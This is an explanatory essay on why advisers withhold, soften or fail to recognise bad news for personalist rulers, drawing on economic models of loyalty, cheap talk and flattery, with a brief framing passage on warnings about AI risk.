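# How advisers mislead personalist rulers, and whether such rulers could hear warnings about AI

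## Personalist rule and the ruler's need for advice

Personalist rule is government in which one person dominates political life. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) describes leaders who have more say over policy than everyone else, often at the expense of rules and institutions, and gives Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Idi Amin of Uganda and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic as examples. A personalist ruler controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no party, army or cabinet can overrule him. But he cannot see most of what he governs, and he relies on people he appointed and can ruin to tell him whether his army can fight, what his factories make and what foreign governments intend. How much of the truth they tell him, and how much of it he takes in, is disputed.

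### Defining and measuring personalism

In an institutionalized autocracy, by contrast, a party, junta or council constrains the leader. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025), a study of economic growth under different regimes, gives Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party as examples, and contrasts them with Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Colleagues can enforce the constraint by removing the leader. In Nigeria in 1975, according to *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Yakubu Gowon's fellow officers overthrew him because they found him indecisive and because he no longer consulted the Supreme Military Council. In Ghana in 1978, Ignatius Acheampong's own chief of staff arrested him and later took his place. A leader who can lose his post this way has a reason to listen to his colleagues, and they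 have some standing to advise him.

Personalism is distinct from harshness. Blattman and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were "hard" autocracies with fairly strong institutions, while Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez combined semi-competitive politics with highly concentrated power. Wright's statistical analysis in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* is compatible with this view. He extracted three dimensions (party dominance, military rule and personalism) from dozens of features of dictatorships and found them unrelated to the usual scores that place countries between democracy and autocracy. A committee may therefore be able to correct the leader of a brutal state even when nobody can correct the leader of a milder one.

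Wright also worked with Barbara Geddes and Erica Frantz on a leading index of personalism in dictatorships. They define personalism by the ruler's "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power" and by the absence of bodies that could veto him, especially the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, adopts this definition. Nobody can observe discretion directly, so coders check each dictatorship every year for eight outward signs of it.

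- **Government and party:** the leader makes access to office depend on personal loyalty; he created a new support party after taking power; he controls appointments to the party's executive committee; that committee is absent or only rubber-stamps his decisions.
- **Security forces:** he personally controls the security apparatus; he promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire; he has created paramilitary units or a presidential guard loyal to himself; he has imprisoned or killed officers from other groups without a fair trial.

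An item response model then combines the eight answers, treating each as an imperfect sign of one hidden quantity, θ, which here is the leader's level of personalism. Examiners use the same technique to infer a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. Frantz and colleagues, who use a close relative of the method for democracies, write the expected answer to item j as g(δⱼ + βⱼθ), where g is an S-shaped (logistic) curve for a yes-or-no item. δⱼ sets how common the sign is at a given level of personalism, and βⱼ sets how sharply it separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones. For dictatorships, the model gives each leader a score between 0 and 1 for each year, with an average a little under 0.4. Democracies need different items, since leaders there seldom have this kind of personal control over the security services. Frantz and colleagues look mainly at the leader's history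 with his party, and whether he founded it is one of the two most informative items.

The score can change while a leader is in office. Gaddafi began in 1969 as chairman of a council of twelve officers. After a faction of the council joined a failed coup in 1975, he cut it to five members, and in 1977 he abolished it. Blattman and colleagues see Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping becoming more personalist in recent years, from different starting points. Across 466 dictators, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that personalism on average rises quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty years. But 93 of the dictators took none of the eight steps, including Leonid Brezhnev in his 18 years in power.

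Dictators who did concentrate power usually began by making appointments depend on loyalty. On the civilian side, 166 started this way, 83 percent of them in their first year, while only 43 started with one of the other three steps. The seven who began on the military side with only a purge fared poorly, lasting less than four years on average. This order matters for advice because the usual first step towards personal rule changes who reports to the ruler, often years before he fully controls the party or the army.

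Researchers disagree about how personalist particular rulers are. Blattman and colleagues compared six measures that might identify personalist autocracies and found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.46, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 for measures of autocracy itself. The six broadly agree about Augusto Pinochet's Chile but disagree about Mao, and two measures by Geddes's team disagree about Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Anyone who claims that personalist regimes as a class do worse at something therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

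### What a ruler has to learn from others

Some of what a ruler needs to know depends on other people's intentions, such as whether a neighbour will fight and whether an ally will send weapons or only promise them. Blattman and colleagues mention that unconstrained rulers may be more prone to errors such as invading a neighbour with a poor understanding of how hard it will resist. Even the readiness of his own forces can be hard for a ruler to judge, because the officers who report on it would be blamed if it were poor.

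Reports of economic output have the same flaw, but inspections can partly correct it. An inspector can weigh grain or steel and catch a false figure, provided that the ruler thinks to send one and local officials have not already bribed or threatened him. Warnings about technical risk are harder to check, because the claim that a dam or a reactor may fail concerns an event that has not happened, and only a few people are competent to judge it. If the ruler acts on a correct warning and prevents the failure, the specialist who gave it looks like an alarmist.

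Elected leaders depend on specialists too. The main difference is the adviser's position. A cabinet minister who thinks the prime minister is making a terrible mistake can take the matter to colleagues, resign, or talk to a newspaper. In a personalist state, members of the inner circle, the few people who report directly to the ruler, owe their careers to him and have nowhere else to take bad news.

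### Withholding, selection and disbelief

Suppose a ruler has told his engineers to fill a new dam by the national holiday, and an engineer on the site finds water seeping under the foundation.

The engineer tells the minister about the seepage. The minister understands what it means, but he also remembers what happened to his predecessor, so he tells the ruler that the dam needs some grouting and will open on time. This is *withholding*, in which an adviser knows the bad news but softens it or does not pass it on. Softening need not involve a lie; it is true, for example, that the dam needs grouting.

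The ruler might instead have dismissed the last minister, a hydrologist with a following of his own, and appointed a former bodyguard. The new minister would not understand the engineer's readings and would report in good faith that all is well. This is *selection*, in which the ruler appoints people who are loyal but less able to recognize bad news. Promising this minister immunity would not reveal anything more, because he is not hiding anything.

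In *disbelief*, the bad news reaches the ruler but he rejects it. Suppose the engineer does get his audience and says plainly that the dam may collapse. The ruler reflects that the foreign banks never liked the project, that the engineer trained abroad, and that people also predicted disaster for the last dam, which is still standing, so he orders the new dam filled.

The valley floods in all three cases, so they look alike from the outside. Afterwards, a ruler who ignored a warning has good reason to deny that he received one, and advisers who kept quiet have good reason to claim that they spoke up. Only records from the time, such as the minister's memorandum or the minutes of the audience, can settle what happened. The three cases also need different remedies. Protecting messengers helps when advisers withhold warnings, but it does little when a minister cannot read the data and nothing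 when the ruler has heard the message and thinks it is a plot.

Real cases can combine the three. If the ruler jails the engineer he did not believe, the next engineer will say less, and the ruler will probably fill the vacant post with somebody safer.

### The dictator's dilemma

Fear is the obvious explanation for why advisers withhold information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the problem its usual name in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. Wintrobe observed that a dictator can command worship but cannot use force or money to find out whether it is genuine. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. The Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every available prize. Some of their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, and Nero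 concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music.

Wintrobe argues that the more a ruler threatens his subjects, the more they fear to say or do anything that might displease him. Threats that should make him safer therefore leave him knowing less about what they really think. He needs that knowledge to stay safe, so he has, in Wintrobe's words, "the more reason" to be insecure.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, use the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania. In late 1989 he walked out on a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968. This time people jeered, film shows his shock, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

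Timur Kuran, another economist, uses the term *preference falsification* for what such crowds do when they cheer. People publicly express a preference they do not hold because expressing their real one would harm them more than pretending. The ruler's own colleagues do this too. Baturo (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, treats the adoration of Stalin in Soviet leaders' speeches, particularly from the early 1930s, as a consequence of his growing power, and attributes such praise to each speaker's fear of exclusion or purge. A ruler learns very little from hearing this praise every day.

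Would-be challengers hear the same cheering as the ruler and also have to guess whether it is sincere. Gehlbach and colleagues argue from a formal model that the dilemma depends substantially on the opposition's beliefs as well as the dictator's. If repression is light, challengers believe the cheering and don't act against him, so he has no dilemma. Heavy repression leads them to discount the cheering, as he does, so it no longer deters them.

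Wintrobe's dilemma in this form concerns popularity. Many writers extend it to everything a ruler hears about his country. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, does so with a model in which advisers' deceptions pile up because correcting an old report means admitting that it was false. This extension is plausible but needs its own evidence. A ruler who doubts a harvest figure can send someone to inspect the barns, but he cannot measure loyalty directly. Unlike a flatterer, an adviser who hides the army's weakness also risks being exposed by a war. Although personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than institutionalized ones, according to Blattman and colleagues, they suggest that the tendency to tell the ruler what he wants to hear can do more damage when he decides alone or in a small group.

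### Why artificial intelligence raises the question, and four answers to it

The dangers that specialists see in artificial intelligence (AI), like flaws in a dam, are technical, so a ruler cannot judge them by looking. The specialists also disagree, so he can find a qualified person to support whatever he already prefers, and an adviser who plays down a danger may be sincere. A dangerous flaw in an AI system often stays invisible until the system fails. A false grain report is exposed when the granary is empty, usually within a year or so, and the ruler then has reason to distrust the official who sent it. A reassuring report about an AI system may go uncorrected for much longer, and the harm may already be done by the time events contradict it.

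Whether a personalist ruler could hear an accurate warning about AI depends on what usually goes wrong between such rulers and their advisers. There are four views on this. Some writers blame fear and the practice of choosing subordinates for loyalty, which implies that information gets worse as rule becomes more personal. Sceptics reply that every hierarchy rewards agreement, including elected governments and private companies, and that dictators are only the most memorable cases. Other writers point to rulers who received good warnings and did not believe them, and argue that braver or abler advisers would have changed little in those cases. The most hopeful view is that autocrats understand the problem as well as their critics do, and that some have built channels that bring them bad news.

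## The view that fear and loyalty leave rulers misinformed

Writers who think that personal rule distorts the information rulers receive usually start with fear. An adviser will report bad news only if his gain from changing the decision, multiplied by the chance that his report changes it, exceeds the punishment he expects.

### What an adviser risks by speaking

Suppose a minister knows that water is seeping under a new dam. He values preventing a flood at 100 and staying out of prison at 60. He thinks a warning has a 10 percent chance of persuading the ruler and preventing the flood, and a 20 percent chance of putting him in prison. The expected benefit of speaking is then 10 and the expected harm is 12, so he says nothing, although he dreads the flood more than prison. If he thought his chance of persuading the ruler was slightly higher, at 15 percent, he would speak.

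A ruler can therefore silence his advisers without becoming harsher, by letting them think he has made up his mind. Advisers are least likely to warn about unlikely or distant disasters, because they gain little by preventing something that may never happen, while they would be punished immediately for speaking. Staying silent is also risky if the ruler later finds out what an adviser knew. But the adviser may hope that he will be in another post by then, or that somebody else will speak first.

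Fear also makes good news less informative. The model of repression by Gehlbach and colleagues includes a formula for how far a ruler can trust a cheering crowd, and the same reasoning applies to a minister's report. Let g be the chance that all is well before any report, and f the chance that a frightened official reports success when things are going badly. After a report of success, the chance that all is well is g/[g + (1−g)f]. If g is 50 percent, a good report raises the ruler's confidence to 91 percent when officials cover up one failure in ten, but only to 53 percent when they cover up nine in ten.

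Bad news remains fully informative in this model, because people who support the ruler have no reason to hide their support. A real ruler may still suspect the motives of whoever brings it.

### Why able subordinates are dangerous

Fear alone would leave a ruler with experts who know the truth but keep it to themselves. Many rulers are worse off. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of research, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that "almost as a rule" dictators end up in an informational vacuum among loyal but incompetent subordinates.

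The same two economists had proposed an explanation in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, calls it the first model of the *loyalty-competence trade-off* in autocracies, the claim that rulers settle for less able subordinates because abler ones are more dangerous to them. Suppose plotters approach a sultan's vizier, or chief minister. A less able vizier cannot tell whether the plot will succeed, so he prudently stays with the sultan. An able vizier can judge its chances, so he stays loyal while the sultan is strong and changes sides when the plot is about to succeed.

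Sonin calls this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. He adds that a ruler favours loyalty more heavily when his hold on power is weak and when he fears what will happen to him after he loses it. One of his examples is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional military leaders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. The trade-off also depends on the job, which is how Sonin explains why several Russian ministers publicly criticized a law retaliating against American sanctions while members of parliament kept quiet. Ministers have more responsibility, so the ruler can tolerate less incompetence in them.

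Subordinates also think about whom they might work for next. In Zakharov's model (*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, 2016), a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. If he loses his post, a later ruler may hire him. An able finance minister can expect the next ruler to want him, so he has less reason to defend this one, whereas a mediocre minister may never get such a good job again. Zakharov finds that less competent subordinates are more loyal, even though competence in the model is unrelated to spotting plots.

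He finds that dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner, so longer tenure is not associated with a better economy. He also finds that dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often, because they want to still be in power then.

Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the danger to a ruler is that his subordinate may try to seize power. Rulers in this model generally pick people of middling competence. Gehlbach's example is Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's right-hand man, who was less brilliant than Trotsky. An incompetent ruler may be unable to trust anybody in the role, as was the case with Idi Amin, who often served as his own minister of defence. A very able ruler can take on a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, although Gehlbach thinks such partnerships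 are rare. If he is right, incompetent rulers, who most need good advice, are the least able to employ people who could give it.

### When an adviser lies about danger

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) use the trade-off to explain how a rational dictator can end up surrounded by bad advisers. In their model, the ruler faces a rival and is vulnerable with probability q, but does not know whether he is. He can choose a safe policy, which always saves him but lowers his payoff, or a risky one, which does not lower his payoff but brings him down if he is vulnerable.

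To find out more, the ruler appoints an adviser who reads the situation correctly with probability t, his competence. At t = 0.5 the adviser is no more accurate than a coin toss, and at t = 1 he is always right. After reading the situation, the adviser learns what reward the rival would give him if the rival won. He then reports to the ruler, who follows his advice.

An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe says so, since lying would gain him nothing. If he sees danger, he has two options.

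- **He tells the truth.** The ruler takes the safe policy and survives, and the adviser collects his wage, w.
- **He says that all is well.** The ruler takes the risky policy. If the ruler really is vulnerable, he falls and the adviser gets the rival's reward. If the alarm was false, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment, k.

The decision turns on how confident the adviser is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that his alarm is false are (1−q)(1−t) to qt. He stays loyal if the rival's reward is at most

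w + [(1−q)(1−t)/(qt)](w+k).

The second term shrinks as t rises, because an able adviser who sees danger is seldom wrong and so has little reason to fear punishment. A smaller bribe is then enough to make him betray the ruler.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on the ruler. In it, q is 0.3, w is 1, k is 9, and the rival's reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so small rewards are common and large ones are rare. The ruler can fall because the adviser missed the danger or because the adviser saw it and lied.

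| | t = 0.6 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reward the adviser will refuse | 16.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Chance that he lies if he sees danger | 3.6% | 17.3% | 48.7% |
| Ruler falls because the adviser missed the danger | 12.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Ruler falls because the adviser lied | 0.7% | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| Ruler's total chance of falling | 12.7% | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Chance that the ruler pays for the safe policy | 44.3% | 33.1% | 17.4% |

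The most competent of the three advisers is the most dangerous to the ruler. He almost never misses a threat, but he lies about nearly half of those he sees. The ruler's chance of falling is lowest when the adviser's competence is about 0.72, so even a ruler who cared only about survival would turn down a more competent one.

The chance of falling doesn't include the cost of the safe policy, which is the ruler's reason for wanting an able adviser. A mediocre adviser raises so many false alarms that the ruler adopts the safe policy 44 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent under the best adviser. The ruler has to weigh this cost against his *stakes*, the difference to him between keeping office and losing it. Egorov and Sonin prove that he chooses a less competent adviser when his stakes are higher and a more competent one when the safe policy costs more. With the same invented numbers,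 a ruler whose stakes are 3.5 times the cost of the safe policy does best with an adviser whose competence is about 0.82. If his stakes rise to 5.5 times the cost, the best choice falls slightly, to about 0.79.

### How repression raises the stakes

A ruler's stakes depend on what happens to him if he loses power. In the model, the winner of each contest chooses whether to execute the loser or spare him. Executing the loser makes a ruler somewhat safer, because he may then face no challenger in the next period. But it also gives him a reputation for killing opponents, so anyone who later overthrows him has a reason to kill him, for fear that he might return and kill again. Egorov says in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that such a ruler is "too dangerous to be kept around."

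Repression raises the stakes for the ruler, so he appoints duller and more loyal advisers, who give him worse advice. Egorov adds in the same article that bad advice creates problems that make the ruler more paranoid and repressive. According to Egorov and Sonin, more effective repression leads the rulers who use it to appoint even less competent people.

The model also allows a stable autocracy in which nobody starts killing. If each leader expects the next to spare him, he can risk appointing able advisers, and he may return to office after losing it. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the post more than once, and that General Santa Anna returned at least five times. They also cite Deng Xiaoping in China and János Kádár in Hungary, who lost power and later regained it. But a repressive outcome is always possible too, because a leader who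 expects to be killed whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy.

Regular changes of leader can interrupt the process. Egorov told Kellogg Insight that China's previous three presidents had each ruled for only about a decade, which kept "resetting the clock". He said the removal of term limits under Xi Jinping may end this.

He also describes a circle of advisers that gradually shrinks until only the most loyal cronies remain. The 2026 model does not produce this gradual decline, because its only measure of reputation is whether a leader has executed an opponent. Every contest involving someone who has leads to the same choice of adviser. The quality of advice can therefore drop once and stay low, but further executions do not reduce it again. The authors acknowledge that this yes-or-no measure is a simplification. One of their earlier models counted past repressions, but it fixed the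 odds of winning each contest and so could not link those odds to the quality of advisers.

### Traitors in the model and flatterers in history

The worked example also raises a difficulty about disasters, because the ruler's chance of falling in a contest drops from 12.7 to 11.8 percent when his stakes rise from 3.5 to 5.5 times the cost of safety. Honest mistakes become more common, but treachery declines by more. This holds for any numbers, since a ruler with more to lose by falling would not pick an adviser who made falling more likely. Needless caution increases in the example. The ruler pays for safety when he is in no danger 11.6 percent of the time, up from 8.7 percent.

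Egorov and Sonin write that duller subordinates ultimately increase "the probability of a fatal policy mistake", but this is hard to reconcile with their own formula for a single contest. A point they mention only briefly connects better to the disasters. A ruler who chooses advisers because they would not betray him also relies on them for questions where betrayal is impossible, such as how a foreign army will fight. On those questions, their incompetence harms him without making him any safer.

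The only liar in the model is a traitor, who hides a danger in order to profit from the ruler's fall. But the paper's historical cases run from Nicholas II's entry into the First World War to Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, and it says that these "do not come from treason" but from inner circles that failed to warn of the likely consequences. Egorov told Kellogg Insight that the people close to Putin had acted like "yes-men". A yes-man reports what he thinks his superior already believes because he wants to keep his job under the present ruler, not because he expects a reward from a rival. Economists have separate models of that kind of flattery.

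The 2026 revision leaves more room for honest mistakes. In the original version, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023), the adviser could misread the ruler's position in only one of the two possible situations. In the revision he can misread it in both, so he may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger in good faith. Missing a real danger is the closest the model comes to the historical cases, and it supports selection as the cause of bad advice much better than it supports fear.

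Harsher punishment makes the dam minister less honest, because he expects to be punished for telling the truth, but it makes the adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model more honest, because he expects to be punished for lying. The difference arises because Egorov and Sonin assume that whoever wins the contest finds out what the adviser saw. Real rulers seldom can find this out. If a ruler cannot tell a lie from a mistake, or a warning from disloyalty, his threats will frighten honest advisers as well as treacherous ones.

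The ruler in the model also always follows the advice he receives, because otherwise he would have had no reason to appoint an adviser. Yet Egorov and Sonin say that before the 2022 invasion Putin ignored expert advice that did not fully support the war. He disbelieved that advice, and choosing his advisers differently would not necessarily have changed this.

Proponents of this view chose their examples because they ended badly, which makes it easy to see bad advice behind them. They accept that each decision was defensible at the time, and that Leopoldo Galtieri's government had some reason to expect a muted British response when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Galtieri also led a military junta, in which other officers shared power. Egorov and Sonin themselves warn in their 2024 survey against mistaking a game between a dictator and a subordinate for a description of an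 actual dictatorship. The models show that a rational ruler can have good reason to prefer worse advisers. Whether rulers generally do so is an empirical question, and proponents cite several studies of appointments that found the trade-off in practice.

Francisco Franco of Spain came to power through a civil war and repressed his opponents severely, so by Egorov and Sonin's argument he should have surrounded himself with loyal mediocrities. Instead he appointed competent technocrats, whose reforms of 1957 to 1959 laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom. In 2023 Egorov and Sonin treated this as an exception to the general pattern. In their 2026 revision they say it is consistent with their model, because repression had fallen drastically before the reforms.

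This explanation does not fit the model well. In the model, a leader can never lose a reputation for repression, so killing fewer people in the 1950s would not have made it safer for Franco to lose power. Zakharov's model fits Franco better, because in it a dictator who cares enough about economic performance hires able people and accepts the risk. But Zakharov also predicts that such dictators lose power sooner, and Franco ruled for sixteen years after the reforms and died in office.

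## The view that every hierarchy rewards agreement

Yes-men are common in companies, where nobody goes to prison for disagreeing, and most of the economists who modelled them had companies in mind. Sceptics conclude that bad advice can be explained without terror or the promotion of loyal mediocrities. In their view, it is enough that an adviser knows more than his superior and wants something from him, and that the superior cannot easily check what he is told.

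### An adviser who wants slightly more

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for advice that is free to give and that nobody can verify at the time. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A better-informed adviser sends a message to the ruler, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a ruler has to decide what share of his army to send to a border. The right share, θ, depends on the enemy's strength and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The general on the border knows θ, but the ruler doesn't. The ruler wants to send θ, while the general, who will command the troops, wants θ + b. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the share he wants and the share the ruler sends.

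The general cannot credibly report the exact value of θ. If the ruler believed him, the general would add b to the true figure. The ruler would expect this and subtract b, so the general would add still more. The ruler can therefore believe only vague messages. Suppose there are two, "below c" and "above c". Wolitzky's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) give the general equation, which for two messages works out as follows.

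- After "below c" the ruler sends the average of the possible values, c/2. After "above c" he sends (1 + c)/2.
- A general who sees that θ is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise generals just to one side of c would switch to the other message. The share he wants, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the ruler's two responses: c + b = 1/4 + c/2.
- Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

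If b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the general can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The ruler then sends 0.15 or 0.65 of the army. A cutoff of 0.5 would not work, because the ruler would send 0.25 or 0.75, and a general who knew that 0.45 was right would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75, so he would falsely say "above". Three messages are possible only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the general can convey nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the original proof of the underlying theorem, but the theorem still stands.

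The general loses from this too. With b at 0.1, his average loss is 0.041 with the two vague messages. It would be 0.01 if he could commit to telling the truth, but he can't make that promise believable.

The ruler can still learn something by asking an adviser to compare options. Wolitzky describes a result by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh about a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. Nobody would believe him if he praised both, but he has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a general who wants a campaign somewhere might honestly tell a ruler which of two neighbours is weaker, though not whether to attack either. Wolitzky cautions that it is unclear whether such results hold if the adviser has small preferences of his own.

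### Paying for the boss's own opinion

The general and the ruler disagree about what to do, whereas Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, describes a conflict that the boss creates by trying to pay for good work. He wants an employee to research a question, but he cannot observe how hard the employee works, and nothing will later reveal the right answer. He can check the report only against his own rough opinion, so he pays more the closer the report comes to it.

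Comparing an employee's estimate with the boss's is a fair test if the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. Both are estimating the same thing, so careful research is the employee's best way to come close to the boss's answer. An employee who has picked up hints of the boss's opinion can get closer by using them.

Suppose a ruler asks an official how many weeks it will take to capture a city. The official's estimate is typically off by two weeks if he researches carefully and by five if he doesn't. The ruler's own guess is typically off by four weeks, and the official can infer that guess from hints to within about two. To match the ruler's guess as closely as he can, an official who has researched carefully should give his research a weight of one sixth and the hints five sixths. If his research points to 20 weeks and the hints suggest the ruler expects two, he reports five.

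The ruler knows his own opinion and can correct the report for its influence, but not for the official's mistakes about what that opinion is. Those mistakes hide the findings of the official's research.

| How the ruler pays | What the official knows of the ruler's guess | Typical error in what the ruler learns |
|---|---|---|
| For closeness to his own guess | Nothing | 2 weeks |
| For closeness to his own guess | Within about 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
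| For closeness to his own guess | Within about 1 week | 20 weeks |
| Fixed salary | Makes no difference | 5 weeks |

On a fixed salary, the official has no reason to shade his report and no reason to work hard. The ruler gets a careless but honest estimate, which is better than a careful one skewed towards his own guess. Prendergast therefore finds that a firm may prefer to drop incentive pay. The ruler loses the official's effort, which in the example would have cut the error from five weeks to two. But incentive pay might not have produced that effort, because an official with good hints about the ruler's guess can come close to it without much research. Prendergast adds that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized.

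Other economists think a better contract could solve the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that "integrity contracts" can induce a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Such a contract works only if the worker trusts the boss to honour it, and nobody can make a personalist ruler keep a promise.

The model also implies that a sensible boss would hide his opinion until the report was in. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses with yes-men make their views clear. It suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. Only the first explanation fits a personalist ruler, who has nobody above him, but both fit his ministers.

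Early warnings about failing projects are hard to buy for a different reason. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study a manager who learns privately whether his project is likely to succeed. His boss can get this information without paying extra only if she will not then intervene in a way that changes the outcome. Intervention makes the result depend less on the manager's early effort, so he has less reason to make that effort. If a ruler cancels every programme whose director admits to trouble, directors who depend on a success bonus will keep quiet, and paying them to admit it reduces what they lose by failing. The ruler could promise not to act on warnings, but then they would be of little use to him.

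### Advisers who want to look well informed

Prendergast's employee conforms because nobody ever finds out the truth. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that advisers often will not be honest even about questions that events will settle, such as how a war will go. In the model, an expert cares only about his reputation for having accurate information. He receives a private signal and makes a report, and his evaluator later compares the report with what happened.

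Suppose everyone at court puts the chance of an easy war at 80 percent. One adviser has a source in the enemy's capital who is right 70 percent of the time, and the source tells him that the war will be hard. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an easy war is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The adviser still thinks an easy war is more likely than not. If the ruler rewards advisers whose predictions come true, the adviser should therefore say "easy". He should say the same if the source reports that the war will be easy. Since he says "easy" whatever the source reports, the ruler learns nothing from him.

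The adviser can mislead the ruler without lying. He can sincerely say that on balance he expects an easy war. But the ruler then doesn't learn that the chance of a hard war has risen from 20 to 37 percent, which might have been enough to make him wait.

In this two-signal version of the model, honesty is possible only while the shared expectation is weaker than the adviser's evidence. If the adviser's source is right 70 percent of the time, the adviser can report honestly when the court puts the chance of an easy war between 30 and 70 percent. Ottaviani and Sørensen also study signals that can take any value on a scale, and find that full honesty is almost never possible with them. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme prediction looks like it came from a bad source.

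Adding advisers does not help. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts with independent information face the same incentives in a group as they would alone. Suppose ten advisers have separate sources, each right 70 percent of the time, and seven of the sources point to a hard war. Taken together, the ten reports would cut the chance of an easy war from 80 percent to 12 percent. But each adviser knows only his own source's report, so all ten say "easy", and the ruler may take their agreement as confirmation.

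*Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* (Boot, Milbourn and Thakor, 2002) finds much the same pattern in companies and names it after the flower that turns towards the sun. In its model, a vice president asks an analyst to assess a project. The more confident she is that the project is good, the more likely she is to conclude that an analyst who rejects it is bad at his job, so the analyst sometimes recommends projects that his own work tells him are poor. If the company accepts the project, its returns eventually show who was right, but a rejected project has no returns to check. Similarly, a minister who talks a ruler out of a war gets no proof that he was right. The paper concludes that executives should not delegate the assessment of projects on which they already have very strong views, because the assessment is not worth its cost.

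### Advisers who want to look loyal

An adviser may also worry about what his report suggests about his motives. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish their model from work by Stephen Morris, among others, in which an adviser builds a reputation for his preferences rather than the quality of his information. Morris called the resulting behaviour political correctness. An adviser who shares all the ruler's aims may hide what he knows if people with bad motives would say the same thing, because he wants the ruler to listen to him next time.

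Suppose one general in five secretly opposes the ruler and will call any war hard, while the other four honestly report what their sources tell them. With the same odds as before, when a general says "hard", the ruler's estimate of the chance that he is an opponent rises from 20 to 40 percent. If the war does prove hard, the estimate falls only to 26 percent, because an opponent would have given the same correct warning. A general who says "easy" removes all suspicion of himself, even if the army is then defeated.

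A loyal general therefore has a reason to say "easy" whatever his source reports. If all the loyal generals do this, only the ruler's opponents warn him, so he has good reason to treat every warning as hostile.

### Flattery and bad news in practice

Researchers can measure flattery in large companies, where the penalties for disagreement are mild. For *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million. They also surveyed the people best placed to flatter those executives, mostly outside directors and senior managers at other firms. The final sample had 451 chief executives and 3,135 managers and directors.

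The managers and directors admitted that in the previous year they had, on average, exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times and claimed to agree with him without fully doing so 3.31 times. One manager recalled in an interview that he had praised a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager did not mention that conditions in the whole industry had been improving, which could have been the main reason for the recovery.

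The researchers then measured overconfidence by comparing each chief executive's rating of his own judgment with the ratings others gave him. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Keeping the old strategy was associated with continued poor results and, eventually, a greater chance of dismissal.

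The heavily flattered chief executives had received roughly as much bad news as the others. The researchers asked how often colleagues had passed on negative information about performance, competitors and the company's strategy, and found no significant relationship with flattery. The chief executives apparently knew that things were going badly but trusted their own judgment too much to blame their strategy. The problem is closer to disbelief than to withholding, so a ruler could receive every unwelcome report and still be harmed by the flattery that came with it.

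However, the correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24. The researchers controlled for many other explanations, including earlier overconfidence and narcissism, but a survey cannot exclude them all. Subordinates were also a small part of the sample. Most of the flatterers wanted favours, such as a recommendation for a board seat, from somebody who could not dismiss them.

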